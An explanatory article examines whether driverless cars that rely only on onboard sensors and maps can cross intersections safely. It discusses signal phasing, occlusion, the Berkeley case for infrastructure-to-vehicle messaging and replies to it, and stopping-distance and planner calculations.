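# Can self-driving cars that rely only on their own sensors and maps cross intersections safely?

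## How intersections work and what a driverless car can know about them

A driverless car carries passengers on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Onboard software uses the car's sensors to identify what is nearby, then controls the steering, throttle and brakes. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, a sister company of Google. Waymo says it had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and that they drove more than four million miles a week.

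Most driverless cars cross intersections using only their sensors and a stored map. They receive no messages from the traffic light, cameras on poles or other vehicles waiting there. Grembek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues, traffic engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, examined this limitation in *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (2019), where "I2V" means infrastructure to vehicle. They argued that more sensors and tireless attention would not fully solve the problem, because some of the necessary information is not available from the driver's position. Judging that claim requires knowing how intersections keep people apart and what the equipment on a car can detect.

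The Federal Highway Administration, in *About Intersection Safety*, attributes roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and about half of US traffic injuries to intersections. In 2022, the latest year in its table, 12,036 of 42,514 traffic deaths (28%) involved an intersection, a count that includes crashes at driveways. Of those 12,036 deaths, 4,204 happened at intersections with traffic signals, including 1,272 that involved someone running a red light. The remaining deaths, about two-thirds, happened where there was no traffic signal.

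The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has newer figures for people outside cars. In 2024, 18% of pedestrian deaths occurred at intersections, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, as did 30% of cyclist deaths, according to its *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists*. (The pedestrian sheet has a separate class for "other locations", so its percentages are not fully comparable with those in the highway agency's table.) All of these numbers are national, and driverless fleets work mostly in big cities, whereas 41% of the 39,254 deaths in 2024 were in rural areas, according to NHTSA's *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026). The national shares show why intersections matter, but they are a poor benchmark for robotaxis.

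### Signals and right of way

At an ordinary four-way intersection with traffic lights, a vehicle arriving from any direction can turn left, turn right or go straight, which makes 12 vehicle movements. Bicycles can make the same 12, and pedestrians have four crosswalks. Many of these paths cross, and the area where two of them cross is called a conflict zone. The middle of the intersection usually has no lane lines to keep road users apart, so something has to make them use each conflict zone at different times.

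Traffic signals keep many conflicting movements apart by giving them separate phases. The Federal Highway Administration, which publishes the national manual on signs and signals, defines a signal phase as the right-of-way, yellow and red clearance intervals "assigned to an independent traffic movement or combination of movements". The red clearance interval is the short pause after the yellow, before any conflicting traffic gets a green. A phase is therefore a turn for one movement, or for several that can safely go together. Northbound and southbound traffic can go straight through at the same time. Eastbound and southbound traffic would cross paths, so the standard American controller is laid out never to run those two phases at once.

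Engineers deliberately leave some conflicts between movements for drivers to resolve. They could in principle give every conflicting movement its own signal phase, but each added phase takes time from all the others. *Signalized Intersections* (2004), a Federal Highway Administration design guide, therefore recommends as few phases as possible. Typical intersections have between two and eight.

The left turn is the main case. When north–south traffic has a plain round green, a northbound driver turning left must cross the southbound lanes while southbound traffic also has a green. This is a permissive turn, which means the driver may go only after yielding. Under the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's version of the national manual's chapters on signals, the turning driver must yield to pedestrians lawfully in the crosswalk, vehicles lawfully in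 the intersection, and oncoming vehicles close enough to be "an immediate hazard". The signal doesn't show whether an oncoming car is that close, so the driver has to see the car, estimate its speed and decide.

In a protected turn, the driver gets a green arrow while the signal holds conflicting traffic at red, so the driver doesn't have to judge a gap in that traffic. The driver must still yield to anyone lawfully in the intersection. Many signals combine protected and unprotected turns, with an arrow for the first cars in the queue and a plain green for the rest.

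A driver facing a round red light may turn right after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, but a red arrow does not allow this. The driver must follow the same rules as after stopping at a stop sign. In the example, a northbound driver turning right on red must find a gap in the eastbound traffic coming from the left. People may be on the crosswalks, and oncoming drivers may have a green arrow to turn left into the same street. According to the manual, a yellow light warns drivers that the green is ending and red will follow, but they are not prohibited from entering the intersection until the light turns red.

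Most American intersections have no traffic signal. At some, only the side street has a stop sign, so its drivers wait for a gap in the main-road traffic. At others, every approach has a stop sign and drivers take turns. Some have yield signs, and intersections on quiet residential or rural roads may have no sign at all. Where there is a signal, a flashing red means the same as a stop sign and a flashing yellow means proceed with caution.

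### What a driver can tell from the lights

The full signal phase is the state of the lights facing every approach, but a driver at the example intersection sees the lights for only one. The driver can infer some of the others. If northbound traffic has a green, for example, eastbound traffic must have a red. But a northbound driver cannot tell from a red light alone whether the eastbound lanes have a green or the oncoming left-turners have an arrow.

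Human drivers fill such gaps with habitual assumptions, which can be wrong. One example, described in the Federal Highway Administration guide, is what traffic engineers call the "yellow trap". A northbound driver has pulled into the intersection on a plain green light and is waiting to turn left when the light turns yellow. The driver assumes that southbound traffic also has a yellow and is about to stop, and so completes the turn. But at some intersections southbound left-turners get a protected arrow at the end of the green, and southbound through traffic keeps its green during the arrow, so the driver turns in front of cars that still have the right of way.

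Engineers can remove this trap by making both left-turn arrows come first, or both last. They can also give left-turning drivers a separate signal that does not follow the through lanes' signal. The 2004 guide classed one such display, the flashing yellow arrow, as experimental, but the current manual gives it a standard meaning, which is to turn with caution and yield.

Signal timing can also be hard to predict. Pretimed signals run greens of fixed length, often with different plans for different hours. Actuated signals use detectors to register waiting or approaching traffic, and the controller lengthens, shortens or skips phases in response. Every phase works this way in a fully actuated signal, but only some do in a semi-actuated one. A driver approaching an actuated green, whether human or software, cannot be sure from past experience when it will turn yellow.

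Sources use the term "split phasing" differently. In the strict sense, it means that opposing approaches get their greens at different times, so all traffic from the north goes, then all traffic from the south. The highway agency's guide describes this as uncommon because engineers can usually find a more efficient plan. Arlington County's *Traffic Signal Phasing Modifications* also uses the strict sense, for a street whose two sides go separately. NACTO, the association of American city transportation officials, also applies the term to signals that separate single movements, such as left turns.

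Writers on driverless cars sometimes use the term "split phasing" much more broadly. Grembek and colleagues list "split signal phases that prevent determining who has the right of way" among the hazards of intersections, but they then describe any signal whose visible face leaves a driver unsure who else may move. That is a real problem, though it has little to do with true split phasing. If anything, true split phasing makes a left turn easier because oncoming drivers have a red light, but the difficulty is knowing that they do.

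### Cameras, lidar, radar and maps

A driverless car has several kinds of sensor because each kind is poor at something.

Cameras capture colour and text, and they are the only sensors on the car that can read a traffic light or a temporary sign. Dirt, rain and glare degrade their images. Waymo (2026) describes 17-megapixel cameras on its newest system, with built-in cleaning and enough dynamic range to keep detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight into the lens.

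Lidar measures distance by firing millions of laser pulses in all directions and timing their reflections, which gives a three-dimensional cloud of points. It supplies its own light, so it works at night. Radar works similarly, but uses radio waves a few millimetres long. It measures both distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Speed is very useful at an intersection, where it often matters most whether a car on the cross street is slowing down.

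Data from one sensor can also help correct another's errors. A camera may detect a stop sign that is really a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Waymo (2021) explains that lidar returns can help the software determine that there is no physical sign there.

Waymo (2024) reported that its newest system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and microphones, with overlapping coverage out to 500 metres. The older Jaguar cars in the fleet carry 29 cameras. A car doing 40 mph takes 28 seconds to cover 500 metres, so on a clear, straight approach, a driverless car is unlikely to fail for lack of sensor range.

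The car also uses a map far more detailed than the one in a phone. Waymo builds its map by having people drive sensor-equipped cars down every street, recording lane lines, crosswalks, stop signs, speed limits and the positions of traffic lights. The software compares the map with live sensor data to locate the car on the road. The map also provides right-of-way information that sensors would struggle to get. In an example from Waymo (2020), the Waymo's sensors detect a car approaching on a cross street, and the map shows that this car has a stop sign, which may be visible to the Waymo only from the back. If the other car is coming too fast to stop, the software can respond before that car reaches the stop line.

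The map records fixed features, such as the position of every signal, but not which approaches currently have a green light or who is standing behind a delivery van.

The sensors don't help with the van either. Light and laser pulses stop at the first solid surface. Radar gets through fog and snow, but a truck body reflects it. A radar echo sometimes arrives by bouncing under a vehicle or off a wall, but this depends on where the objects happen to be and can't replace a direct view. Waymo describes its lidar picture as a bird's-eye view, and an engineer can rotate the point cloud to look at it from above, but there will still be a patch with no points behind each parked truck.

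This blocking of a view is called occlusion, and it happens throughout the day at the example intersection. When two drivers face each other in the middle, both waiting to turn left, each one's vehicle hides the oncoming through lane from the other. A bus may hide a second lane as well. Human drivers face the same problem. The car's software can treat the hidden lane as possibly occupied, creep forward for a better view, or wait for the other vehicle to go.

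Microphones can detect some road users that are out of sight, because sound travels round corners. Waymo reports that its cars can often detect a siren and its direction of travel before the ambulance or fire engine comes into view. Microphones are less useful for detecting cyclists, who make almost no noise.

### What "sensor-only" leaves out

A sensor-only vehicle drives by its own sensors and stored maps, without live messages from signals, roadside sensors or other vehicles. Which sensors it should carry is a separate question. Tesla builds its system on cameras alone, while a Waymo vice president told Fortune (2025) that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net", but both companies' cars are sensor-only by this definition. The Berkeley engineers' complaint is about what lies out of the car's view, and adding lidar only gives a better picture of what is already in view.

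Sensor-only cars do still receive map updates over the air. When a Waymo car comes across a closed road, it can reroute and pass the change to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. This information comes from another vehicle, but it describes changes to the road, such as a closure, a new crosswalk or an extra lane. It does not include where a cyclist in a hidden lane will be one second from now, which a car crossing the intersection would need to know.

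They can also ask staff elsewhere for confirmation or guidance, which is called remote assistance. The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that these staff, by Waymo's account, "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", and that only a US-based team handling crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet, which is too few to watch every left turn. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wrote to seven companies about the practice, said it raised questions about how autonomous the cars are. That is a fair question about a car that has stopped to wait for advice, but it is less relevant to a conflict that unfolds in two seconds, because the car has no time to ask anyone.

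Supervised driver assistance is a different product from a driverless car, though it may share much of the same technology. The car steers and brakes, but a human behind the wheel must pay full attention and take over when the system fails. A driverless car has no such backup. The highway agency's term "driving automation system" covers both kinds, and so do many news reports. The difference matters when reading crash records, because with driver assistance a good record may be due to the human's interventions, and a bad crash may involve a failure by the system, the human or both.

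### Three meanings of "safe"

People who argue over whether these cars cross intersections safely often have different tests in mind.

One test of safety is whether self-driving cars crash less than human drivers would. This requires a human benchmark, which is the number of crashes expected if people drove the same distance in the same areas. Because the test compares averages, a company can pass it even if its cars have some crashes that look foolish. Waymo makes this kind of claim when it says the data so far indicate that its cars are reducing injuries and deaths where it operates.

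A stricter test is that the car has no crash it could have avoided. A car can fail this test without being legally at fault. If it enters on green and is hit by a driver running a red light, it is blameless, but starting slightly later might have prevented the crash. Whether a crash was avoidable also depends on what speed and information we assume the car could have had. A collision with a cyclist who came out from behind a bus may have been unavoidable at the car's original speed, but avoidable at half that speed, or at the original speed if a roadside camera had sent a warning. The Berkeley argument is about such warnings, which could have prevented some crashes even in a fleet with an excellent average safety record.

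The remaining test is whether the car obstructs other traffic. A car that stops whenever it is in doubt will have few crashes but may still block a junction or a fire engine. This happened on a large scale one Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some of the stopped robotaxis blocked others.

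## The argument that a car's own sensors miss information it needs

Grembek and colleagues, engineers at Berkeley, thought cities and carmakers were both overlooking crashes that happen because someone lacks information, such as whether a cyclist is coming up on the far side of the van in the next lane. When they submitted their paper to a journal in March 2018, both groups were promising to eliminate most serious crashes. Cities had adopted Vision Zero plans, which narrow roads, shorten crossings and slow traffic. Carmakers said driverless cars would eliminate the 94% of crashes that involve human error.

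The 94% figure comes from a federal crash survey, which said the figure was not meant to blame the drivers. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same Berkeley group, points out that the 94% includes crashes attributed to false assumptions about what other people would do. Following the safety engineer Philip Koopman, the paper puts the share due to overt errors, such as drunk driving or breaking traffic rules, at about half. Good sensors and tireless attention should prevent many of those crashes, but they do less to prevent crashes caused by a reasonable guess that turns out to be wrong.

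### Four gaps

*Introducing an Intelligent Intersection* (2018), by the same team of Grembek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues (the cover misspells his name as "Germbek"), lists information that drivers lack at intersections. A driver cannot see the signals facing the other approaches, so someone turning right does not know who else has the right of way across the turn. Drivers also do not know when the light will change, and may misjudge whether they have time to get through. Stopped vehicles in the next lane can hide other road users. Some people also move illegally, and a driver with a green light may not notice in time that someone on the cross street is running the red.

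The signal controller, a computer in a roadside cabinet, already has the information about the lights, so it mostly just has to broadcast it. Warning cars about a hidden cyclist or someone running a red light is harder, because somebody has to install detectors for them.

All four gaps affect human drivers as much as driverless cars, and the engineers present them that way. Human drivers still get through nearly every intersection unharmed. The list identifies crashes that either kind of driver might avoid with more information, so it can't show that driverless cars are worse than people at crossing intersections.

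### A right turn on red

The engineers work through one manoeuvre in detail, a right turn by a northbound car that has stopped at a red light. Seven other paths cross the car's path, so it has seven conflict zones to get through. For each zone, the car's software must establish early enough whether anyone else will be there at the same time as the car. If so, the engineers assume that the car can avoid them by slowing down or speeding up.

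| Who could cross the car's path | What settles the conflict |
|---|---|
| Cyclist from the south, also turning right | The car's own view |
| Pedestrian on the south crosswalk, in front of the car | Unsettled |
| Car from the west, going straight | Unsettled |
| Cyclist from the west, going straight | Unsettled |
| Cyclist from the north, turning left | The car's own view |
| Car from the north, turning left | The car's own view |
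| Pedestrian on the east crosswalk | The red light |

The red light removes the conflict with pedestrians on the east crosswalk, because they walk alongside northbound traffic and have a "don't walk" signal when northbound cars have a red. The car's sensors can detect the cyclist beside it and the two road users turning left from the north. But a vehicle waiting in the left-turn lane next to the car blocks the view to the west, so the car can't detect a pedestrian about to step out from behind that vehicle, or a car or bicycle approaching from beyond it.

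Knowing the full signal phase could help here. When this car has a red light, the other signals can be in any of four configurations. In two of them, eastbound traffic has a green, so the pedestrian, the other car and the cyclist may all be moving, and all three conflicts remain. In the third, only the pedestrian may go. In the fourth, all three have to wait, and this car can make its turn. Under the engineers' proposal, the intersection would broadcast its full signal phase ten times a second, so the software would know which configuration applied.

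The pedestrian-only configuration occurs on real streets, for example where pedestrians get a few seconds' head start on the cars. It doesn't quite fit the engineers' earlier simplification that each crosswalk gets its walk signal together with the traffic beside it.

The benefit of the broadcast depends on how the red time divides among the four configurations, which the engineers do not estimate. Where two busy streets cross, eastbound traffic probably has a green for much of the northbound red. During that time, the broadcast only confirms that traffic in the hidden lane has the right of way, and the car still can't detect whether anyone is there.

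The reasoning also depends on everybody obeying the signals. In the last configuration, the engineers treat the three hidden road users as unable to move because they have a red light or a "don't walk" signal. But the software can learn only who is allowed to move from the full signal phase, not who is moving, so a hidden cyclist who ignores the red could still reach the conflict zone.

For the conflicts that remain, the engineers define a blind zone, the stretch of each hidden path from which someone could arrive before the car gets through the furthest conflict zone. If the turn takes four seconds, the blind zone is about 175 feet long for a car doing 30 mph, about 70 feet for a cyclist doing 12 mph, and about 16 feet for a pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace. A slower turn makes all of these zones longer.

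Under the engineers' scheme, the car could turn on red if street detectors showed that all three blind zones were empty. Otherwise, it should wait for its green light. The hidden pedestrian, car and cyclist must all stop then, so the vehicle in the next lane no longer matters.

### Six common situations

Besides the worked example, Grembek and colleagues list six common situations in which drivers lack information. They don't say which gap each situation matches, but it is clear for most of them.

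1. A driver turning right on red cannot tell whether opposing traffic has the right of way. The missing information is the state of the other signals, and a limited line of sight makes the problem worse.
2. A driver turning right on green needs a couple of seconds to work out which way a pedestrian is walking.
3. A driver following another car does not know when the light will turn yellow, and the car in front may react abruptly when it does. This is the timing gap.
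4. A driver turning left on green cannot detect a vehicle turning right into the same lane. The other vehicle is hidden.
5. A vehicle waiting to turn left hides a pedestrian on the crosswalk from a driver turning right on red. This is also a hidden road user.
6. Someone runs a red light, which is the illegal movement.

The slow reaction to a pedestrian doesn't fit the list of gaps well. The pedestrian is in plain view and may be doing nothing illegal. The driver doesn't know what the pedestrian intends to do, and neither the state of the lights nor a detector on a pole would reliably reveal that. Better prediction from the car's own sensors might help as much as any information sent from the roadside.

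### Can a car work out the other signals for itself?

Gaps in what the car knows about the traffic lights are the easiest to narrow without a radio. Its software can already use its own light to rule out some combinations of the other signals, and a detailed map could rule out more. For example, if the map records that the oncoming approach has no left-turn arrow, the software need not consider a protected left turn from that side. Reading the other signals directly is less promising because signal heads face the drivers they are meant for and usually have visors. A camera on another approach may see a glow at best.

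Moving traffic is a better clue. Cars streaming out of the street on the left almost certainly have a green, and a queue standing still there probably has a red. Westbound traffic is weaker evidence about eastbound traffic, because the two often get green together but split phasing gives it to them at different times. When the street looks empty, the software can't infer the light's color from traffic. The danger then is a single car behind the van that has a green and no reason to slow down.

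The time of the next signal change is harder to infer. A fleet could learn the schedule of a pretimed signal by driving past it repeatedly, but an actuated signal has no fixed schedule. A pedestrian countdown beside the car's own lane gives some warning, though the green may continue after it reaches zero. Even the proposed broadcast would not remove this uncertainty because, as Grembek and colleagues note, the intersection itself has to estimate when an actuated signal's phase will end.

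A car can therefore often make a good guess about the other signals, but a broadcast from the controller would be more reliable. Sometimes both the guess and the broadcast would be wrong about who should go, such as when a police officer is directing traffic against the lights. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* in November 2026 that Waymo had issued a recall partly over how its cars handle manually controlled intersections, which aren't on the Berkeley list.

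None of these clues reveals a hidden road user, and that gap is where the argument is strongest.

### Danger or delay

Grembek and colleagues describe the problem as a dilemma. A driver who can't see the whole conflict zone has to guess whether someone is hidden there. Going slowly wastes time if nobody is there, while going at normal speed risks a crash if somebody is. Missing information forces this choice, but the driver's response determines the balance between delay and risk, so a sensor-only car isn't necessarily dangerous.

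In the right-turn example, the safe choice is to wait until the light turns green. The engineers say this could take up to two minutes, a full signal cycle. They add that many driverless cars at the time never turned right on red, so those cars had to wait for green.

Germbek and colleagues say that informing a vehicle about its potential blind zones would make it safer, while informing it about who is in them would make it more efficient, because it could proceed at normal speed when the zones were empty instead of "disengaging, inching forward, or stopping and waiting". This weakens the case that a car needs outside help to be safe, because a car can find its own blind zones. The method in their report needs only a map, not a roadside computer. It starts at the point where a driver has to decide, draws lines from there to a grid of points one metre apart on the conflicting lane, and marks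 every point whose line passes through another lane where a queue could stand.

Other researchers have designed onboard systems that make similar calculations. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) describes a system that estimates which hidden areas matter, places imaginary vehicles in them and calculates the risk of meeting one. Its designers relied on the car's own sensors because most intersections have no roadside equipment. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) go further in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, with a planner that guarantees the car will not collide even if there are hidden road users. It tracks where a hidden road user could be. It also accounts for what the car may be able to see a moment later, so it can be less cautious than a planner that ignores future views. They demonstrated it in simulation. Any guarantee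 of this kind depends on assumptions about how fast a hidden road user can move.

The delay can also be much shorter than two minutes. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024) describes a simulated left turn in which a stopped vehicle blocked the view of oncoming traffic. A car that allowed for hidden vehicles finished the 102-metre route 3.8 seconds later than an imaginary car that could see everything. A third car, which treated the hidden lanes as empty, slowed down but did not stop, and had a higher risk of collision. These results come from one scenario with a handful of simulated vehicles, so they don't establish a typical delay.

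A delay of a few seconds at every blocked turn adds up for a busy fleet and for the people queuing behind its cars. A car that stops where other drivers don't expect it may also create risks. Roadside information could reduce these delays and risks even if it prevented no crashes by the car itself.

Grembek and colleagues had little direct evidence that driverless cars were handling intersections badly. They reported that in California, between October 2014 and April 2018, 58 of 66 crashes involving such cars happened near intersections. That share means little without knowing how many intersections the cars had crossed, and they complained that companies' test reports did not disclose this. Shetty and colleagues cite a federal finding that "turned with obstructed view" was almost 335 times as likely to be the critical reason for an intersection crash as for a crash elsewhere. A high ratio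 is expected because most turns happen at intersections, and it does not show how often a blocked turn ends in a crash.

Grembek and colleagues conclude that both driverless cars and Vision Zero plans "will be more productive" if intersections supply the information that road users lack. They do not claim to prove that sensor-only driving must fail. The worked example supports their modest conclusion well because it shows specific things that a car could learn from the roadside but not from its own position.

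### Stronger claims

The same team made stronger claims in *Safe Operation of Automated Vehicles in Intersections* (Germbek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues, 2018), a report for California's transportation department. They wrote that a car's onboard capability "will not be sufficient except in the simplest intersections", such as those where nobody may turn and the car has a clear view of every approach. They said most intersections would need their own sensors for driverless cars to operate safely. The report's analysis of conflict zones and blind zones is much the same as the journal paper's. That analysis doesn't establish so broad a conclusion, because a car can also operate safely by waiting for its green light or edging out until it can see.

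Shetty and colleagues, who argue that driverless cars "cannot guarantee safety in the absence of connectivity", address that objection. They accept that a car could stay safe by accepting delays, but they criticise a proposal from Mobileye, a company that develops driver assistance and self-driving systems. Under Mobileye's rules, a car makes only manoeuvres that would stay safe whatever other road users, seen or unseen, might reasonably do. Shetty and colleagues reply that a car that never leaves the garage is also perfectly safe. They think applying such rules strictly would stop cars from making ordinary left turns and merges in busy traffic.

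They calculate that a car turning left across oncoming traffic, with a queue of vehicles blocking its view, would have to watch for 443 seconds and see no oncoming vehicle before it could be confident enough to turn. The risk they allow the car is that of human drivers at Market and Octavia Streets, the San Francisco intersection with the highest rate of crashes of this type.

But the same calculation assumes that drivers there make 100 left turns an hour. If each driver at the front of a single lane watched for 443 seconds, only about eight could turn in an hour. So human drivers must be achieving that crash rate with much shorter waits. They may edge forward for a better view, or oncoming drivers may slow down for them, and a driverless car could benefit from both. The 443-second figure is evidence that one particular decision rule is impractical, not an estimate of how long a well-designed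 car would have to wait.

Others have made the same general argument, usually with less analysis. IEEE (2022), in its connected vehicle newsletter, called V2X "pivotal" for automated vehicles because cameras, lidar and radar can't see through barriers or predict what other people intend to do. V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything, means radio messaging between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users. But a radio message can reveal a driver's intention only if that driver's vehicle sends one, and most cyclists and pedestrians carry no device that would. Hao (2025), in *Research Challenges and Progress in the End to End V2X Cooperative Autonomous*, describes driving by onboard sensors alone as "inherently limited" and names intersections and hidden crosswalks among the places where this leads to unsafe manoeuvres.

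In the motor trade press article *V2X the Missing Link to Full Autonomy*, Nazarov (2023) claimed that driverless cars without connections had "failed to show an advantage over human-driven vehicles". This claim is more testable than the statement that a camera can't see through a truck, because crash records can confirm or refute it.

### The replies

Few critics deny that cars have blind spots. Their main objection is to making a car depend on information that may not arrive. Brad Templeton, a long-standing writer on driverless cars, wrote in 4brad's *The DSRC/V2V/Connected Car Emperor has no clothes* that "no sane designer" plans to rely on a live connection, because the car has to work without one. (DSRC is a short-range radio system for vehicles, and V2V means vehicle to vehicle.) Developers have said much the same. Argo, a self-driving company, had tested messages from roadside equipment.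 Hall, an executive there, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) that it was designing for the world "as the world is, not as we'd like it to be". Argo treated roadside data as one more sensor input.

Aria Etemad of Volkswagen, who coordinates a European research project on automated driving, raised a commercial objection to depending on connectivity in Intertraffic's *Do autonomous vehicles need connectivity?*. If a car needs a warning system that only Germany has installed, he said, Volkswagen can sell it only in Germany. In the same article, Tom Alkim, a former European Commission official, attributed carmakers' reluctance to liability and "trust issues". Henk Schuurman, of the Dutch national road operator, thought connections could still make cars safer when combined with their own sensors. Most of their examples were roadworks and bad weather on motorways, where a warning can arrive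 minutes ahead. A hidden cyclist at an intersection leaves far less time, so the message would have to be faster and more reliable.

The Berkeley proposal partly addresses the worry about dependence. In the right-turn example, the intersection sends a message when the blind zones are empty, and a car that receives no message waits for its green light. A broken radio would therefore delay the car but not send it into traffic. A false message that the zones were empty would be far worse, and Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that connections expose cars to malicious attacks.

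Templeton sees that risk as a reason to do without messages between cars. In Robohub's *Will robocars use V2V at all* he warned that an attack could spread from one car to others with the same weakness, and said the benefit was small because a driverless car already has to detect everything around it. He made an exception for vehicles that the sensors can't see, such as one coming round a blind corner. That exception covers much of what worries the Berkeley engineers. But in 4brad's *V2V vs. the paths to a successful networked technology (Part 1)* he suggested that better sensors in cars and traffic lights could prevent some of the same crashes. A sensor on a car helps its buyer from the first day, whereas a radio for exchanging messages with other cars is of little use until many of them have one.

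## Calculations and simulations of driving with a blocked view

Basic physics determines how slowly a driverless car must pass a blocked view and how far it must see before it crosses, given values for its reaction time, its braking and the speed of any hidden road user. Most of the disagreement is about the hidden road user's speed.

### Stopping within the visible distance

Suppose a hazard comes into view at distance d while the car is travelling at speed v. During its reaction time t the car keeps that speed and covers a distance vt. It then brakes with deceleration a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers another v²/(2a). It stops in time if

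vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

A car that can see 15 metres, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes firmly at 6 m/s² has a highest safe speed of about 10.7 m/s, or 24 mph. At that speed, it travels a little over 5 metres before the brakes act and nearly 10 metres while braking. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the same car needs to see 22 metres at 30 mph and 36 metres at 40 mph.

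The safe speed depends a good deal on the assumed reaction time and braking. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with braking of 6.5 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, which covers both recognising an object and the brakes responding. Those values bring the safe speed for 15 metres of view down to 20 mph. The paper also notes that braking in winter can fall below 1 m/s². At 1 m/s², the safe speed for the same view is 11 mph, even with a half-second reaction time.

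For a pedestrian who may be standing behind a parked van, d is the distance to the point where the pedestrian's path would meet the car's. The limit applies only if the pedestrian could get there before the front of the car has passed. Sideways clearance helps because the pedestrian has further to walk and the car's sensors can see round the van sooner. With little clearance, the limit becomes very low. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing a large parked recreational vehicle with one metre of clearance on a 50 km/h street, assuming that a hidden person would walk out at 1.6 m/s, an ordinary pace. The car had to start slowing about 20 metres before the parked vehicle, and its limit fell below 1 m/s for a short stretch.

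### Crossing before hidden traffic arrives

A car stopped at a stop sign needs T seconds to cross the main road and clear the last conflict zone. In that time, a vehicle moving at speed u covers a distance of u × T. If the car can see that far along the main road and that stretch is empty, no vehicle travelling at u or slower can reach the conflict zone before the car has left it.

Five seconds is a reasonable value for T. A car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² travels 25 metres in that time, enough to cross five lanes and bring its own tail clear. If traffic on the main road moves at 40 mph, the car must see about 89 metres. If a hidden driver is doing 60 mph, it must see 134 metres. A car that had checked only 89 metres would meet the 60 mph driver after 3.3 seconds, with 1.7 seconds of its crossing still to go. (The Berkeley engineers' blind zones come from the same multiplication.)

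This condition assumes that the approaching driver does nothing to avoid a collision. A driver at 40 mph who notices the crossing car, reacts within a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in about 45 metres, half the distance required by the crossing condition. People who pull out into busy roads often rely on approaching drivers to brake. A driverless car could do the same and would wait less, but its safety would then depend on the other driver paying attention.

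The stopping and crossing conditions meet at the point where the car can no longer stop before the first conflict zone. Until then, it doesn't need to know what is coming, because it can still stop. After that, it can clear the conflict only by finishing the crossing, so it must have the longer view before it reaches that point.

### Edging forward

Drivers get that longer view by creeping forward, and nearly all of the gain comes just before they draw level with the edge of the obstruction. Suppose the front corner of a van is 4 metres ahead of a car's sensor and 1.5 metres to the left, and traffic from the left uses a lane 10 metres ahead. By similar triangles, the line of sight past the van meets that lane 1.5 × 10 ÷ 4 = 3.75 metres to the left, so the car sees only that much of it. After creeping forward 3 metres, the car sees 10.5 metres of the lane. Another 80 centimetres extends the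 view to about 47 metres, and 10 centimetres more extends it to over 90.

Moving sideways away from the van also helps, because doubling the gap between the sensor and the van doubles the view. Mounting sensors at the front corners of the car helps too, because they pass the van's edge before a sensor on the roof does.

Creeping can endanger pedestrians, because moving forward four metres will often take the car over the stop line and into the crosswalk, where someone may be walking out from behind the same van. The stopping condition still applies there, with a much smaller d. With the example values, if the car can see only one metre of the crosswalk beyond the van, it can go no faster than 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace. In some places creeping doesn't improve the view, because the vehicle blocking it is right next to the lane the car needs to see.

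Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report to California's motor vehicle department, which described 11 occasions when a safety driver had to take over a test car because something blocked the sensors' view.

### Planning for the worst hidden road user

A planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. To handle a blocked view cautiously, it assumes there is a vehicle at the edge of every blind zone and calculates everywhere that vehicle could be over the next few seconds, given limits on its speed and acceleration. Engineers call these positions the reachable set. The planner accepts a manoeuvre only if the car can stay clear of the whole set or stop before entering it.

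The planner by Nyberg and colleagues repeats this five times a second. It generates many possible speed profiles for the next five seconds and checks each for two things. The profile must avoid a collision in the most likely future, where visible vehicles carry on as predicted and nobody emerges from hiding. It must also leave the car able to stop without hitting anyone who could be hidden. If no profile passes both checks, the car carries out the emergency stop it checked in the previous cycle. The guarantee holds because the car starts with a safe stop available and never makes a move that would leave it without one.

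They tested it on a road with a crest instead of at an intersection. The car's target speed was 15 m/s (34 mph), but its view shrank from 50 metres to 15 as it neared the top, and in half the runs a stationary vehicle stood on the far side. When the planner ignored the hidden stretch, the car could not stop in time. Adding a safety filter, a separate check that overrides an unsafe plan, let the car stop just short of the obstacle. But the filter also triggered emergency braking when the road was empty, after which the car accelerated hard until the filter intervened again. The full planner slowed down earlier and avoided these interventions. Much of the discomfort people associate with cautious software may come from adding a safety check to a planner that ignores hidden areas.

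A formal safety model defines mathematically when a situation is dangerous and what each vehicle must then do, so that engineers can prove things about cars that follow it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye rules that Shetty and colleagues criticise. RSS is based on blame. Its rules are designed so that a car following them would never cause a crash, although other vehicles might still hit it.

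At a junction, RSS gives one route priority over another. Two vehicles on crossing routes are a safe distance apart if the one without priority could still react and brake before entering the other's route, if one is ahead and the other could stop behind it, or if they cannot occupy the same patch of road at the same time. When none of these holds, the situation is dangerous and RSS specifies who must brake. A green light gives a route priority, but because RSS's designers hold that "right of way is given, not taken", the car must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the intersection if it has room.

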